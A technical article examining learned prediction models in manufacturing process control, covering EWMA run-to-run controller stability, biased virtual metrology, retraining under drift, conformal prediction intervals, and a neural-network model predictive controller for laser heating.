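GRAPE's R² of 0.96 in the blind test overstates how well it predicts line width. In the first test on the same data set, its R² was only 0.19, yet its typical error was smaller, at 0.165 compared with 0.210 in the blind test. R² rose because the line width later moved abruptly to a new level, which increased the spread of values from about 0.18 to 1.03. A method can get most of the 0.96 by following that jump. Repeating the last measured value would score roughly 0.94 if the wafers scattered independently around the new level by about 0.18, but none of the seven baselines does this.

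Without the running average of errors, GRAPE's R² falls to −0.44 on the smaller data set and −0.59 on the larger one. The running average requires real measurements, and in the test one is available after every prediction. In a fab that measured every wafer, virtual metrology would only save time. With one measurement per lot, the correction would take many more wafers to adjust to a jump.

### The standard run-to-run controller

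The most common run-to-run controllers in chip manufacturing use an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent results the most weight. Wang and He, in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*, describe the standard form. The controller assumes that the output y, such as etch depth, changes by b for each unit of a setting u, such as etch time. It lumps everything else that affects the output into a disturbance a. After run t, it updates its estimate of the disturbance and calculates the next setting:

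a(t) = w(y(t) − b·u(t)) + (1 − w)a(t−1)

u(t+1) = (T − a(t)) / b

T is the target, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the controller reacts to the latest result. The true gain g usually differs from the assumed gain b. To see the effect, note that the previous setting satisfied b·u(t) + a(t−1) = T. Substituting this into the first formula gives a(t) = a(t−1) + w(y(t) − T), so the setting changes by −w(y(t) − T)/b. The machine responds with its true gain, and as long as nothing else changes,

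y(t+1) − T = (1 − w·g/b)(y(t) − T)

Each run multiplies the error by 1 − w·g/b. The error dies out only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires

0 < w·g/b < 2

Wang and He simulate a process with a true gain of 0.049 and an assumed gain of 0.011. With a weight of 0.15, w·g/b is 0.67 and the loop is stable. Raising the weight to 0.6 increases w·g/b to 2.67, so each correction overshoots by more than the original error. The table applies their gains to a starting error of 1 nanometre and adds a case in which the assumed gain has the wrong sign.

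| Run | Error with w = 0.15 | Error with w = 0.6 | Error with w = 0.15 and b = −0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −4.68 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 7.83 | 7.74 |

Lowering the weight fixes the instability in the middle column, but not a wrong sign. If g and b have opposite signs, w·g/b is negative for every positive weight, so the factor is always greater than 1 and each correction pushes the output further from the target. A weight of 0.01 only slows this divergence, with the error doubling about every 16 runs.

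A learned gain can easily have the wrong sign. In the invented pressure example near the start, a line fitted between 10 and 30 millitorr has a slope of 8, but the true slope at 80 millitorr is −4. A controller that used this line to hold the etch rate by changing the pressure would be unstable there at any weight. A model trained on production records can also get the sign wrong. If operators lengthen the etch whenever the etch rate falls, long etches and shallow trenches appear together in the records, and the model may learn that etching for longer reduces the depth.

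The phototransistor data show a similar reversal. Across all runs, later wafers had lower gain on average, but in one run the gain rose strongly with wafer order. A single slope fitted to all the runs would have the wrong sign for that run.

Late measurements narrow the range in which a run-to-run controller is stable. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, analyse controllers whose measurements arrive late or irregularly. For a constant delay of one run, their equation gives the stability condition 0 < w·g/b < 1 + w, where w is the EWMA weight, g is the true gain and b is the assumed gain. If w is 0.6 and the true gain is three times the assumed one, w·g/b is 1.8, and the delay makes an otherwise stable controller unstable.

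*On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers* gives a sufficient condition for stability at any fixed delay. For a single setting, the true gain must have the same sign as the assumed gain and be less than twice as large. Engineers can therefore make this controller safer by deliberately assuming a high gain. Ai and colleagues warn that this can have the opposite effect in a more elaborate version, the double EWMA controller, when there is a delay.

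When a process drifts, a controller with a low weight leaves the output further from its target. According to Wang and He, if the output drifts by δ per run, a stable controller settles at a constant offset of bδ/(gw), where b is the estimated gain, g the true gain and w the weight. If the estimated gain is correct, a weight of 0.2 and a drift of 0.2 nanometres per run leave wafers 1 nanometre off target on average. A weight of 0.6 reduces this to 0.33 nanometres, but makes the controller react more to random variation, raising the variance of the output from 1.11 to 1.43 times that of the random variation itself.

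If the gain keeps drifting, no fixed weight will keep this controller stable forever. Wang and He recommend updating the gain estimate in that case, as many etch and polishing controllers do.

### When the measurement is itself a prediction

Now suppose a virtual metrology model supplies y, and its predictions are always too high by d. The controller receives y + d and drives that to the target:

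y + d → T, so y → T − d

In one example, the target etch depth is 100 nanometres, the gain is correct, the weight is 0.4 and the predictions are 4 nanometres too high. The first wafer is exactly on target.

| Wafer | Predicted depth (nm) | True depth (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 102.4 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 101.4 | 97.4 |
| 5 | 100.5 | 96.5 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

The process was fine until the controller moved it off target, but a chart of the predictions shows a disturbance that the controller removed. If the specification is 97 to 103 nanometres, every wafer from the fourth onwards fails. The etch time also changes, but it would change in the same way to correct a real disturbance, so nobody can discover the error from the data in the loop until someone measures a wafer.

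A lower weight delays this outcome without reducing the final error. Random prediction errors are less harmful because the controller averages over them. With a weight of 0.4, independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 nanometres add only 1.5 nanometres of scatter to the product, while a constant error of 4 nanometres shifts the product by the full 4 nanometres.

The fab will usually have to scrap the affected wafers, but a shallow etch that still passes the electrical test may become a latent defect.

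### Real measurements and checks on the predictions

Regular physical measurement is the most direct defence against biased predictions, but one wafer is rarely enough. Suppose the difference between measured and predicted depth scatters by 3 nanometres from wafer to wafer. A single difference of 4 nanometres could be chance. Averaging nine wafers reduces the uncertainty to 1 nanometre, so an average difference of 4 nanometres would clearly indicate a bias. At one measurement per lot, that takes nine lots, or 225 wafers. Measuring three wafers per lot reduces this to three lots.

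The real measurements also have to correct the prediction model. If the controller in the example treats an occasional real measurement like any other reading, it moves the depth from 96 to 97.6 nanometres for the next wafer. The biased predictions then bring the depth back to within 0.4 nanometres of its old value in three wafers. Subtracting the estimated bias from later predictions removes the cause of this drift. The 2009 patent by Cheng and colleagues includes a tuning step of this kind, which adjusts the model with each new measurement. Full retraining takes more work, and the next section covers it along with prediction intervals.

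The patent proposes two checks on predictions for unmeasured wafers. One, the reliance index, compares two different kinds of model, such as a neural network and a regression, trained on the same wafers. Each model gives a prediction with a bell curve around it, and the index is the area where the curves overlap. If the curves have the same width, they overlap by 62 per cent when the predictions are one standard deviation apart, and by 32 per cent when they are two apart. Engineers set the threshold at the overlap that corresponds to the largest difference they will accept between the two predictions.

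The similarity index measures how far a wafer's sensor data lie from the training data, usually as a Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x lists the wafer's sensor values, μ lists their averages over the training wafers, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the sensors vary together. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. If both read two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If one reads two above and the other two below, the distance is 8.9. Each reading on its own is equally unusual in both cases, but the second distance is larger because the two sensors normally rise and fall together.

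The patent sets the threshold at two to three times the largest value among the training wafers, so a wafer can lie well outside the training data and still pass. The formula also needs more training wafers than sensor values, because otherwise S has no inverse. The etch data that TabPFN-3.5 used has 23,373 columns and only 1,226 wafers, so it would need compression first.

The patent treats a wafer's prediction as trustworthy if the wafer passes both checks and as unreliable if it fails both. If only the distance is too large, engineers look for the sensors that deviate most. If only the difference between the models' predictions is too large, the prediction may be wrong even though the inputs look familiar, and the patent calls for further investigation.

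In the later patent, Cheng and colleagues connect these checks to the controller. If the reliance index is too low or the distance too large, the controller makes no correction from that wafer or uses the previous prediction. Otherwise, the reliance index multiplies the controller's gain. After a set number of runs, the multiplier switches to one minus the index, so a more reliable prediction then leads to a smaller correction. Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013) warn in *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* that an unreliable prediction can be worse for control than no prediction. Their evidence for the scheme comes from five simulated rounds.

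Neither check reliably detects the constant bias in the example. The two models can make the same error, as can surrogates trained on the same data. The distance is calculated only from the sensor data, which may look normal even when a new product or a worn part changes how the readings relate to the result.

The phototransistor study has the same limitation. Amirabgir and colleagues label predictions as high, medium or low trust according to the Gaussian process's uncertainty. They explain that high trust means only that the training data include similar recipes. About half the variation in gain is between runs, so a familiar recipe can still give an unexpected result in a new run.

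### AMEC's deployment figures

AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching and deposition machines, has one of the largest reported deployments of learned run-to-run control. The city's economy and informatisation commission published the company's figures on 17 October 2026 in *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效*, an entry in its guide to AI in manufacturing.

AMEC's system combines physics with production data in a model that predicts the result of a recipe. Reinforcement learning uses this model to search for better settings within limits set by the hardware and the process window. The machine then runs the recipe, and the system uses wafer measurements to update the model and the next recipe. It also adjusts the recipe in advance using measurements from the preceding process step.

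AMEC reports that one round of optimisation improved uniformity by more than 88 per cent in a typical etching case, and that the average improvement across several machine types and production lines was more than 50 per cent. It also reports that rework caused by poor control fell by 30 to 50 per cent, and that the system has been validated and put into production on dozens of lines.

The published account does not define uniformity or give its value before and after. It also omits the number of wafers covered, the original rework rate, and whether the comparison was with manual tuning or a well-tuned standard controller. Halving the rework rate would avoid rework on 100 of every 10,000 wafers if the original rate was 2 per cent, but on only one if it was 0.02 per cent.

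AMEC also says that optimisation time fell from weeks or months to seconds. This appears to cover only the search within the model, since a single etch can take minutes and the wafers still need measuring. The account includes no figures for prediction error and no reports of failures. It describes feedback from measurements but omits how many wafers the fabs physically measure and whether predictions ever replace those measurements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how exposed the system is to a hidden bias.

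## Process drift, retraining and prediction intervals

A model that predicts product quality becomes less accurate as suppliers, machines and the weather change. The most detailed public test of ways to correct this comes from Merck, a German company that makes chemicals for chip production. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining schedules on about 1,200 batches of one process chemical, made over five years. The researchers all worked for Merck, and the data are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

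The plant typically makes three or four batches a week. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses environmental conditions and laboratory results for the raw materials to predict one quality measure of the finished chemical. This is a form of virtual metrology, but the prediction comes before production, so staff can still choose different lots of raw material.

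### Sudden and gradual drift

During the five years, a raw-material supplier changed its production site. About 70 per cent of the batches used material from a consistent source, and the other 30 per cent were affected by the change. When Gao and colleagues reduced the data to two main patterns of variation, the batches before and after the change formed separate clusters with little overlap, although the materials were supposed to be equivalent. In this case of sudden drift, a model trained only on the earlier cluster has to extrapolate to the later one.

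The records also show gradual drift. The team divided more than 40 months of data into eight blocks of about 100 batches each, and the distribution shifted slightly from block to block. They attribute this to worn and corroded equipment, changes in temperature and humidity, and ageing materials. Drift can also recur, as *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out. Seasonal changes can cause recurring drift, as can a filter that repeatedly clogs and is replaced.

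Either kind of drift can change the inputs, and this change is visible in the laboratory data before production starts. Drift can also change how the inputs relate to the result. The error then appears only when someone measures the product, as with the worn parts in the previous section.

### Retraining every 5 or every 100 batches

Gao and colleagues divide each prediction error by the distance between the control limits:

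r = |actual − predicted| / (upper control limit − lower control limit)

They call a prediction good if r is at most 0.25, mediocre if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and poor above that. If the error is more than 0.5, a batch predicted to land exactly in the middle of the range is really outside the control limits.

Without retraining, many errors were larger than the full distance between the limits, and some were more than twice that distance. Always predicting the midpoint would have kept the error to at most half that distance (r ≤ 0.5) for every in-control batch, so the old model was less accurate than this constant prediction when it made such large errors on those batches.

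Retraining every 100 batches, or about every six to eight months, helped only a little. Retraining every five batches, or about every nine to twelve days, cut out-of-range predictions by roughly 80 per cent, and most errors were then below 0.25.

Other results in the study are less impressive. After the sudden shift, retraining every five batches halved mediocre predictions but reduced poor ones by 25 to 30 per cent. Under gradual drift, it reduced mediocre predictions by about 20 per cent and poor ones by 10 to 15 per cent. Gao and colleagues do not explain how these figures fit with the 80 per cent. Retraining may have shrunk the largest errors without bringing many of them below 0.5.

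An alternative is to retrain only when a monitor detects drift. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) does this for a metal 3D-printing process. Its detector triggered an update even when nobody had disturbed the process, because the nozzle kept rising and the model's recent training data covered only a small region. The update improved the predictions.

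Gao and colleagues prefer a fixed retraining schedule because a monitor of prediction errors reacts only after the predictions have worsened. They also argue that a monitor could hardly improve on their results, since accuracy kept rising with more frequent retraining, up to the most frequent schedule they tried. But they did not test a monitor, and the same trend suggests that retraining after every batch might do better still.

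### Old data, new data and retuning

A retrained model can use all past batches or only the most recent ones. The team tried windows of 25, 50, 100 and 200 batches and found little benefit beyond 100. After the sudden shift, a fixed window of 100 and a growing data set worked about equally well when the model was retrained often.

Under gradual drift, the growing data set was more dependable and reduced mediocre predictions by 5 to 15 per cent on every schedule. The fixed window gave erratic results, and with retraining every 100 batches, some categories of error were up to 40 per cent more common than with no retraining. A window of 100 batches covers only six to eight months, so a training set from one summer and autumn may contain no winter data. However, the growing data set retains batches from the supplier's old site after they are no longer relevant.

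Gao and colleagues also tested retuning the random forest at each retraining by searching again for the best number and depth of trees. Retuning made little difference to mediocre predictions but improved the figures for poor ones by 10 to 20 percentage points, with more variation between results. It also lengthened training by 40 to 60 per cent. Because poor predictions are a minority in a well-maintained system, they recommend retuning only when a model keeps performing badly, rather than in routine updates.

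That is reasonable for planning production, but not for a safety-relevant check, which depends on these rare, large errors. The extra computing time is also a weak objection when the model trains on about 100 rows every week or two. The need for more data is a stronger objection, because retuning requires batches for comparing the candidate settings.

### How a conformal interval works

Even with frequent retraining, some error remains, and a single predicted value gives no indication of its size. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. In the simplest version, engineers set aside n batches that they do not use for training and record the size of the model's error on each. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the interval is

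ŷ(x) ± q, where q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error

Here ŷ(x) is the prediction for the new batch, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a 90 per cent target, 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 units and the model predicts 50, the interval runs from 47 to 53.

If the new batch is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, although a bad model produces wide intervals.

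High coverage requires a lot of data. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) builds control charts with conformal prediction and sets α to 0.0027 to match the usual three-sigma limits. The formula then gives a finite limit only with at least 370 past errors. At Merck's rate of production, collecting them would take about two years, and the process would drift in the meantime.

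The ranking argument relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the old and new batches is equally likely. Burger calls this a formal version of a stable, in-control process. Drift breaks the assumption because the newest batches tend to have the largest errors. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the interval covers 90 per cent of them. If a change of supplier then makes the predictions two standard deviations too low on average, the same interval covers only 36 per cent.

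Merck's model trains on about 100 batches, so setting many aside would weaken it. The team therefore used a variant called CV+, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*. CV+ divides the batches into K groups and trains K models, each without one of the groups. Each batch's error is then measured with the model that was not trained on it. To predict a new batch, the software goes through the old batches one by one. It takes the new-batch prediction from the model that left out that old batch, then subtracts and adds the old batch's error to get a lower and an upper value. With 99 old batches and a 90 per cent target, the interval runs from the 10th smallest lower value to the 90th smallest upper value.

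CV+ uses all the data, but its guarantee is weaker. When there are few groups, Barber and colleagues' bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − 2(1 − 1/K) / (n/K + 1)

For 100 batches, five groups and a 90 per cent target, CV+ guarantees only 72 per cent coverage. Coverage is usually close to the target in practice, but Gao and colleagues' claim that CV+ preserves the usual conformal guarantee is too strong. The weaker guarantee also requires exchangeability.

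In the Merck data, coverage fell below 90 per cent without retraining, and retraining every five batches brought it back towards that level. The team suggests tracking coverage over recent batches to monitor how well the model is working. This is useful but slow at Merck's pace, because a window of 20 batches takes five to seven weeks to fill. Over 20 batches, the intervals of a model with 90 per cent coverage would miss two results on average, but they would miss five or more about 4 per cent of the time by chance.

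### Out-of-control batches and false alarms

Using predicted values alone, Gao and colleagues identified in advance only 1.9 per cent of the batches that ended up outside the control limits. When they instead flagged every batch whose 90 per cent interval crossed a control limit, they caught more than 80 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because no false-alarm rate is reported, and flagging every batch would catch 100 per cent. The intervals are about half as wide as the control range, so a batch is flagged, because its interval crosses a limit, unless its predicted value falls in about the middle half of the range.

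Suppose that 50 of 1,000 batches are out of control and the method flags 40 of them. If it also flags 10 per cent of the good batches, there are 95 false alarms, and about 30 per cent of flags are correct. Staff might accept that. If it flags 40 per cent of the good batches, there are 380 false alarms, fewer than 10 per cent of flags are correct, and staff would probably learn to ignore them.

Much of the improvement probably comes from a stricter threshold. Predictions from a model like this vary less than the real results, so they rarely reach the control limits. Flagging every predicted value within a quarter of the range from a limit would have caught many of the same batches without prediction intervals. Conformal prediction has the advantage of deriving this margin from the model's measured errors and widening it when those errors grow.

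### Why coverage fell near the upper limit

The 90 per cent coverage of a prediction interval is an average over all batches, so it does not guarantee that 90 per cent of out-of-control batches will be flagged. When Gao and colleagues sorted the batches into 20 equal groups by actual quality value, coverage was above 90 per cent in the middle of the distribution but below it near the control limits, especially the upper one. Prediction errors were also larger there.

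Some loss of coverage at the extremes is unavoidable, even with a perfect model. If half the variation in a process is predictable, the rest is random, and both parts are normally distributed, the model's 90 per cent interval covers 98 per cent of batches whose true value is at the process mean, but only 25 per cent of those at a three-sigma control limit. A batch usually reaches the limit because its random part was unusually large, and the model cannot predict that part.

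This does not explain why the upper limit was worse than the lower one. Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause is a variable that affects quality but is missing from the data. They also mention poor data quality and the small number of training batches with extreme values. More frequent retraining cannot supply a missing variable. A method that raised coverage to 90 per cent near the limits would need wider intervals, perhaps wider than the control range.

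The team argues that the problem matters less in practice because Merck would choose raw materials that put the predicted value in the middle of the range, where coverage is high. But they measured coverage by actual value, not predicted value, so the high coverage applies to batches that turned out to be in the middle. Some batches predicted to be there will end up elsewhere. In the perfect model above, coverage is 90 per cent for every predicted value, so aiming for the middle does not increase it.

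If the main concern is missing out-of-control batches, engineers can set the alarm threshold using only past out-of-control batches. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes methods of this kind. For example, engineers could give each of 19 such batches a risk score and set the threshold at the lowest score. A new out-of-control batch of the same kind would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold. The false-alarm rate could be high, and the 1 in 20 limit would not apply to a new kind of fault.

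### Conformal methods for drifting data

Conformal prediction can be adapted to drift by giving recent batches more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is limited by the weight given to old data and how much those data differ from new data. If batches from before a supplier change carry 30 per cent of the weight and are completely different from the new ones, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 60 per cent. Reducing their weight to 5 per cent raises the guarantee to 85 per cent.

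Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the interval after every result. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that updates the half-width q:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α)

Here e(t) is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 1 unit, each miss widens the interval by 0.9 units on either side, and each success narrows it by 0.1. The width is therefore steady when one interval in ten misses.

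This rule needs no assumption about drift. If no error can exceed B, and the starting width is between 0 and B, the number of misses in T batches differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. With B = 10 and η = 1, the difference is at most 11. Coverage is then at least 88.9 per cent over 1,000 batches, but it could be as low as 79 per cent over 100. At Merck, 1,000 batches would take about five or six years.

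Larger adjustments tighten this bound but make the intervals fluctuate even when the process is stable. Gui and colleagues proved that a method can guarantee that its long-run coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. They also proved that guaranteeing a faster rate makes the intervals less accurate on stable data.

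Late laboratory results slow the adjustment of prediction intervals. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a five-step delay splits the update into five separate sequences, each updated by only every fifth result. Their simulations suggest that the harm depends largely on how long past errors remain informative compared with the delay.

More elaborate methods do not always improve on the basic rule. In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) withdrew their earlier claim that their drift-aware method narrowed intervals by 28 per cent for electricity demand and 42 per cent for temperature. The method had used a better underlying forecast than its competitors. When all the methods used the same forecast, the differences were 0.0 and 0.9 per cent.

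None of these methods can protect the first batches after an unexpected change. This is because the interval has to be fixed before the true value is known, as *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains. A large enough shift can make the next interval miss almost every time. After a known change of supplier, measuring every batch is safest. A 90 per cent interval based only on errors from the new material needs at least nine such errors, which take two to three weeks of production to collect at Merck.

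### When retraining absorbs a fault

Frequent automatic retraining can also teach a model that a fault is normal. Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, measured this effect on an industrial-scale test rig that carries air and water. Their detectors learn normal sensor behaviour and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty samples found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

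| Fault | No adaptation | Adaptation to all new data | Adaptation to control variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leakage | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Air blockage | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Adapting to all incoming data made the detector much worse at finding air leaks but much better at finding diverted flow. On a second rig with six faults, adapting changed the scores by no more than 0.07 in either direction. Adapting can therefore harm detection, but only in some cases, and a detector that never adapts can also fail badly.

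Sun and Fink's own method, in the last column, adapts only to variables that operators set, such as the air and water flows, and not to the sensor readings that would reveal a fault. Part of its advantage may come from extra training on 500 samples of normal operation under the new conditions.

Detecting a change in a process is easier than telling whether it is a failure. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) used simulated data from a steel rolling mill that switched between four products and had one bearing failure. Its detector noticed all four changes within 50 samples but could not tell which was the failure. Standard anomaly detectors flagged the new products as well as the failure. The paper proposes showing an operator how the adapted model's use of each sensor has changed, and letting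 the operator decide whether the change is a failure.

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proved that data from one sensor cannot distinguish a slow change in the process from an equal drift in the sensor itself, if the process could plausibly change that fast. In simulations, a single-sensor method detected 207 sensor drifts but attributed only 2 of them to the instrument. With a second sensor that measured the rate of change, it correctly attributed 198 of 213.

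The Merck study did not test whether retraining could make the model treat faults as normal, and the risk there depends on how the plant uses the model. If the process develops a fault and the model is retrained on the resulting bad batches, it may correctly predict more bad batches, and comparing its predictions with fixed control limits will flag them. But an alarm based on the gap between predicted and measured quality will stop as retraining narrows that gap. If the laboratory instrument drifts, retraining fits the model to the false readings, and both kinds of check can fail.

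Engineers can reduce these risks by keeping an older version of the model running for comparison and by checking the laboratory instrument against a reference sample. They can also find the cause of a change before retraining, as *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) proposes for industrial process models. Finding the cause takes time, so it conflicts with a schedule that replaces the model every five batches unless the plant has a quick way to approve each new version.

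## A learned model inside a real-time controller

A run-to-run controller has minutes or hours between corrections, but some processes go wrong much faster. A laser turning a sharp corner on a metal surface can overheat the metal within a few milliseconds, so the controller has to change the laser power during the scan. Researchers have tried learned models in such controllers for laser heating and metal 3D printing.

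### Predict, choose, apply and repeat

One common method is model predictive control, which Chen, Karkaria and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Decision-Making for Digital Twin in Additive Manufacturing with Model Predictive Control*, describe as a repeated planning problem. At each step, the controller measures the state of the process, x₀, and looks for the best inputs over the next N steps:

choose u₀, …, u_N₋₁ to minimise the total cost
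subject to x̂ᵢ₊₁ = f̂(x̂ᵢ, uᵢ), with every x̂ᵢ and uᵢ within its limits

Here uᵢ is the input at step i (such as laser power), x̂ᵢ is the predicted state, and f̂ is the model. The objective function usually penalises distance from a target and large inputs. The controller applies only the first input, u₀, then measures the process again and solves a new problem from that measurement.

A predictive controller can reduce the power before the laser reaches a corner, whereas an ordinary feedback controller reacts to an error that has already happened. But the predictive controller applies its limits to predicted states, so the real process can break a limit that the plan satisfies.

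### Holding a surface between 760 and 800 kelvin

*Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky, July 2026) examines this risk in simulation. A laser follows a fixed path over a stainless steel plate, and the controller can change only the laser's power, from 0 to 20 watts. The hottest point on the surface has to stay between 760 and 800 kelvin (487 to 527 °C). The main danger is where the laser returns to metal it has just heated, such as at a sharp corner.

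Every 0.125 milliseconds, the controller plans the next five power values:

minimise Σ(Pᵢ/20)² + 10 Σ(change in Pᵢ/20)² + 1,000,000 Σεᵢ
subject to T̂ᵢ ≤ 800, T̂ᵢ + εᵢ ≥ 760 and 0 ≤ Pᵢ ≤ 20

T̂ᵢ is the predicted peak temperature, and εᵢ is any shortfall below 760 K. Because a cold plate cannot reach 760 K at once, the formula allows a shortfall but penalises it heavily. It allows no excess over 800 K. The first two terms favour low, steady power.

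A neural network predicts all five temperatures at once. Its inputs are the planned powers, the laser's positions and velocities, the current peak temperature, and the current temperatures at the next five places the laser will reach. These last five temperatures show whether the metal ahead is already hot. When Halilovic and colleagues replaced them with the position of the current hot spot, the typical error on an unfamiliar path rose from 13.2 to 53.0 K.

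The network makes one prediction in 0.42 milliseconds, about 1,200 times faster than the physics simulator, which takes 515 milliseconds. The control tests used the simulator in place of a real steel plate. At each step, the simulator supplied the temperature readings and calculated how the plate would respond to the chosen power.

### Two training sets and nearly equal errors

Halilovic and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on 320 simulations each. The baseline set contained equal numbers of horizontal back-and-forth paths, vertical ones and spirals. The other set had 64 simulations of each of these path types and 128 with sharp random corners, half of them turns of 120 to 170 degrees. Both sets used the same kinds of random power signal. Some signals held a value for several steps, some changed at every step, and some switched between zero and full power.

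The first test was open-loop, meaning the predictions did not influence the process. Each network predicted new simulations with random power, five steps at a time. One test path was a diagonal with a sharp reversal, which neither network had seen in training.

| Path | Typical error, baseline (K) | Typical error, corner-trained (K) | Worst error, baseline (K) | Worst error, corner-trained (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
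| Vertical | 3.7 | 5.9 | 27.7 | 37.2 |
| Spiral | 4.9 | 8.8 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Diagonal (unseen) | 13.0 | 14.2 | 79.9 | 71.2 |

This test did give a warning. The baseline network's typical error was about three times as large on the diagonal as on the familiar paths, and both networks' worst errors there were nearly twice the width of the temperature band. But these results would have given an engineer little reason to choose the corner-trained network over the baseline.

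### What happened in closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the model's output changes the process, which in turn feeds back to the model. Halilovic and colleagues ran the controller for 320 steps on each path and began scoring it after the first ten, when the plate had heated up.

| Network | Path | Highest excess over 800 K | Steps above 800 K | Largest one-step error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Vertical | 0.0 | 0 | 11.1 |
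| Baseline | Spiral | 0.0 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Baseline | Diagonal | 51.1 | 22 | 91.1 |
| Corner-trained | Vertical | 5.8 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Corner-trained | Spiral | 2.7 | 5 | 23.9 |
| Corner-trained | Diagonal | 1.4 | 1 | 37.7 |

At the reversal on the diagonal path, the baseline network predicted a temperature 91 K too low. The controller left the power too high, and the surface reached 851 K. Although the controller received the true temperature at every step, it took 22 steps, or 2.75 milliseconds, to bring the surface back below the limit.

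With the corner-trained network, the surface exceeded the limit by 1.4 K for a single step, down from 51.1 K. The study's abstract reports a reduction from 91 K to 1.4 K, which compares a prediction error with an overshoot. The largest prediction error fell from 91.1 to 37.7 K and changed from an underestimate to an overestimate of the temperature, so the controller cut the power early.

The difference is large, but it comes from one trained network per data set and one unfamiliar path. Halilovic and colleagues also designed the corner-rich data to fix this kind of failure, so they already knew about the diagonal path, even though it was new to the network. Some further evidence comes from networks they retrained on the corner-rich data with four different planning lengths, which exceeded the limit by 0 to 7.1 K on the vertical and diagonal paths. They did not retrain the baseline network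 in the same way.

### Why random tests miss the dangerous states

A controller that works well keeps the surface temperature inside the band almost all the time, so when the laser turns at a corner, it moves back into steadily heated metal. Random power rarely produces this condition. Power drawn uniformly from 0 to 20 watts averages 10 watts, while the controller averaged about 14 watts on the diagonal, so the metal behind the laser was usually cooler in the random tests.

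The figures from Halilovic and colleagues suggest that the plan was at the lower limit of the temperature band, although they place the danger near the upper limit, where they say the controller constantly operates. If the highest temperature and the largest error occurred at the same step, the network had predicted 851.1 − 91.1 = 760.0 K, the value towards which the penalty on power pushes the plan. In that case, the first 40 K of the error fell within the band, and the remaining 51 K was the overshoot.

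Average errors do not reveal the failure, even in closed loop. On the diagonal path, the typical one-step error was 17.2 K for the baseline network and 14.8 K for the corner-trained one, but the baseline overshot by 51 K and the corner-trained network by only 1.4 K. On average, the baseline network's predictions were 3.3 K too high, which is slightly on the safe side. A closed-loop test therefore has to report the worst violation and where it happened.

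When one control policy generates the training data and a different one uses the model, the states reached under the second policy drift away from the data. Any controller that uses a model trained this way faces a version of this problem, which *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) lists as a limitation of its own method.

A model can also predict well and still control badly, because control depends on how the result changes when the input changes. Suppose a surface is 14 K too hot and each watt adds 7 K. The right correction is to cut the power by 2 watts. If the model predicts the present temperature perfectly but assumes 3.5 K per watt, the controller would cut 4 watts and leave the surface 14 K too cold. Run-to-run control has the same wrong-gain problem on a much longer timescale.

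Halilovic and colleagues checked these slopes on the spiral path. The network's slope had the right sign at every point tested, but it was off by an average of 2.8 K per watt, compared with a typical value of about 7 K per watt. They did not report the same check at the corner of the diagonal.

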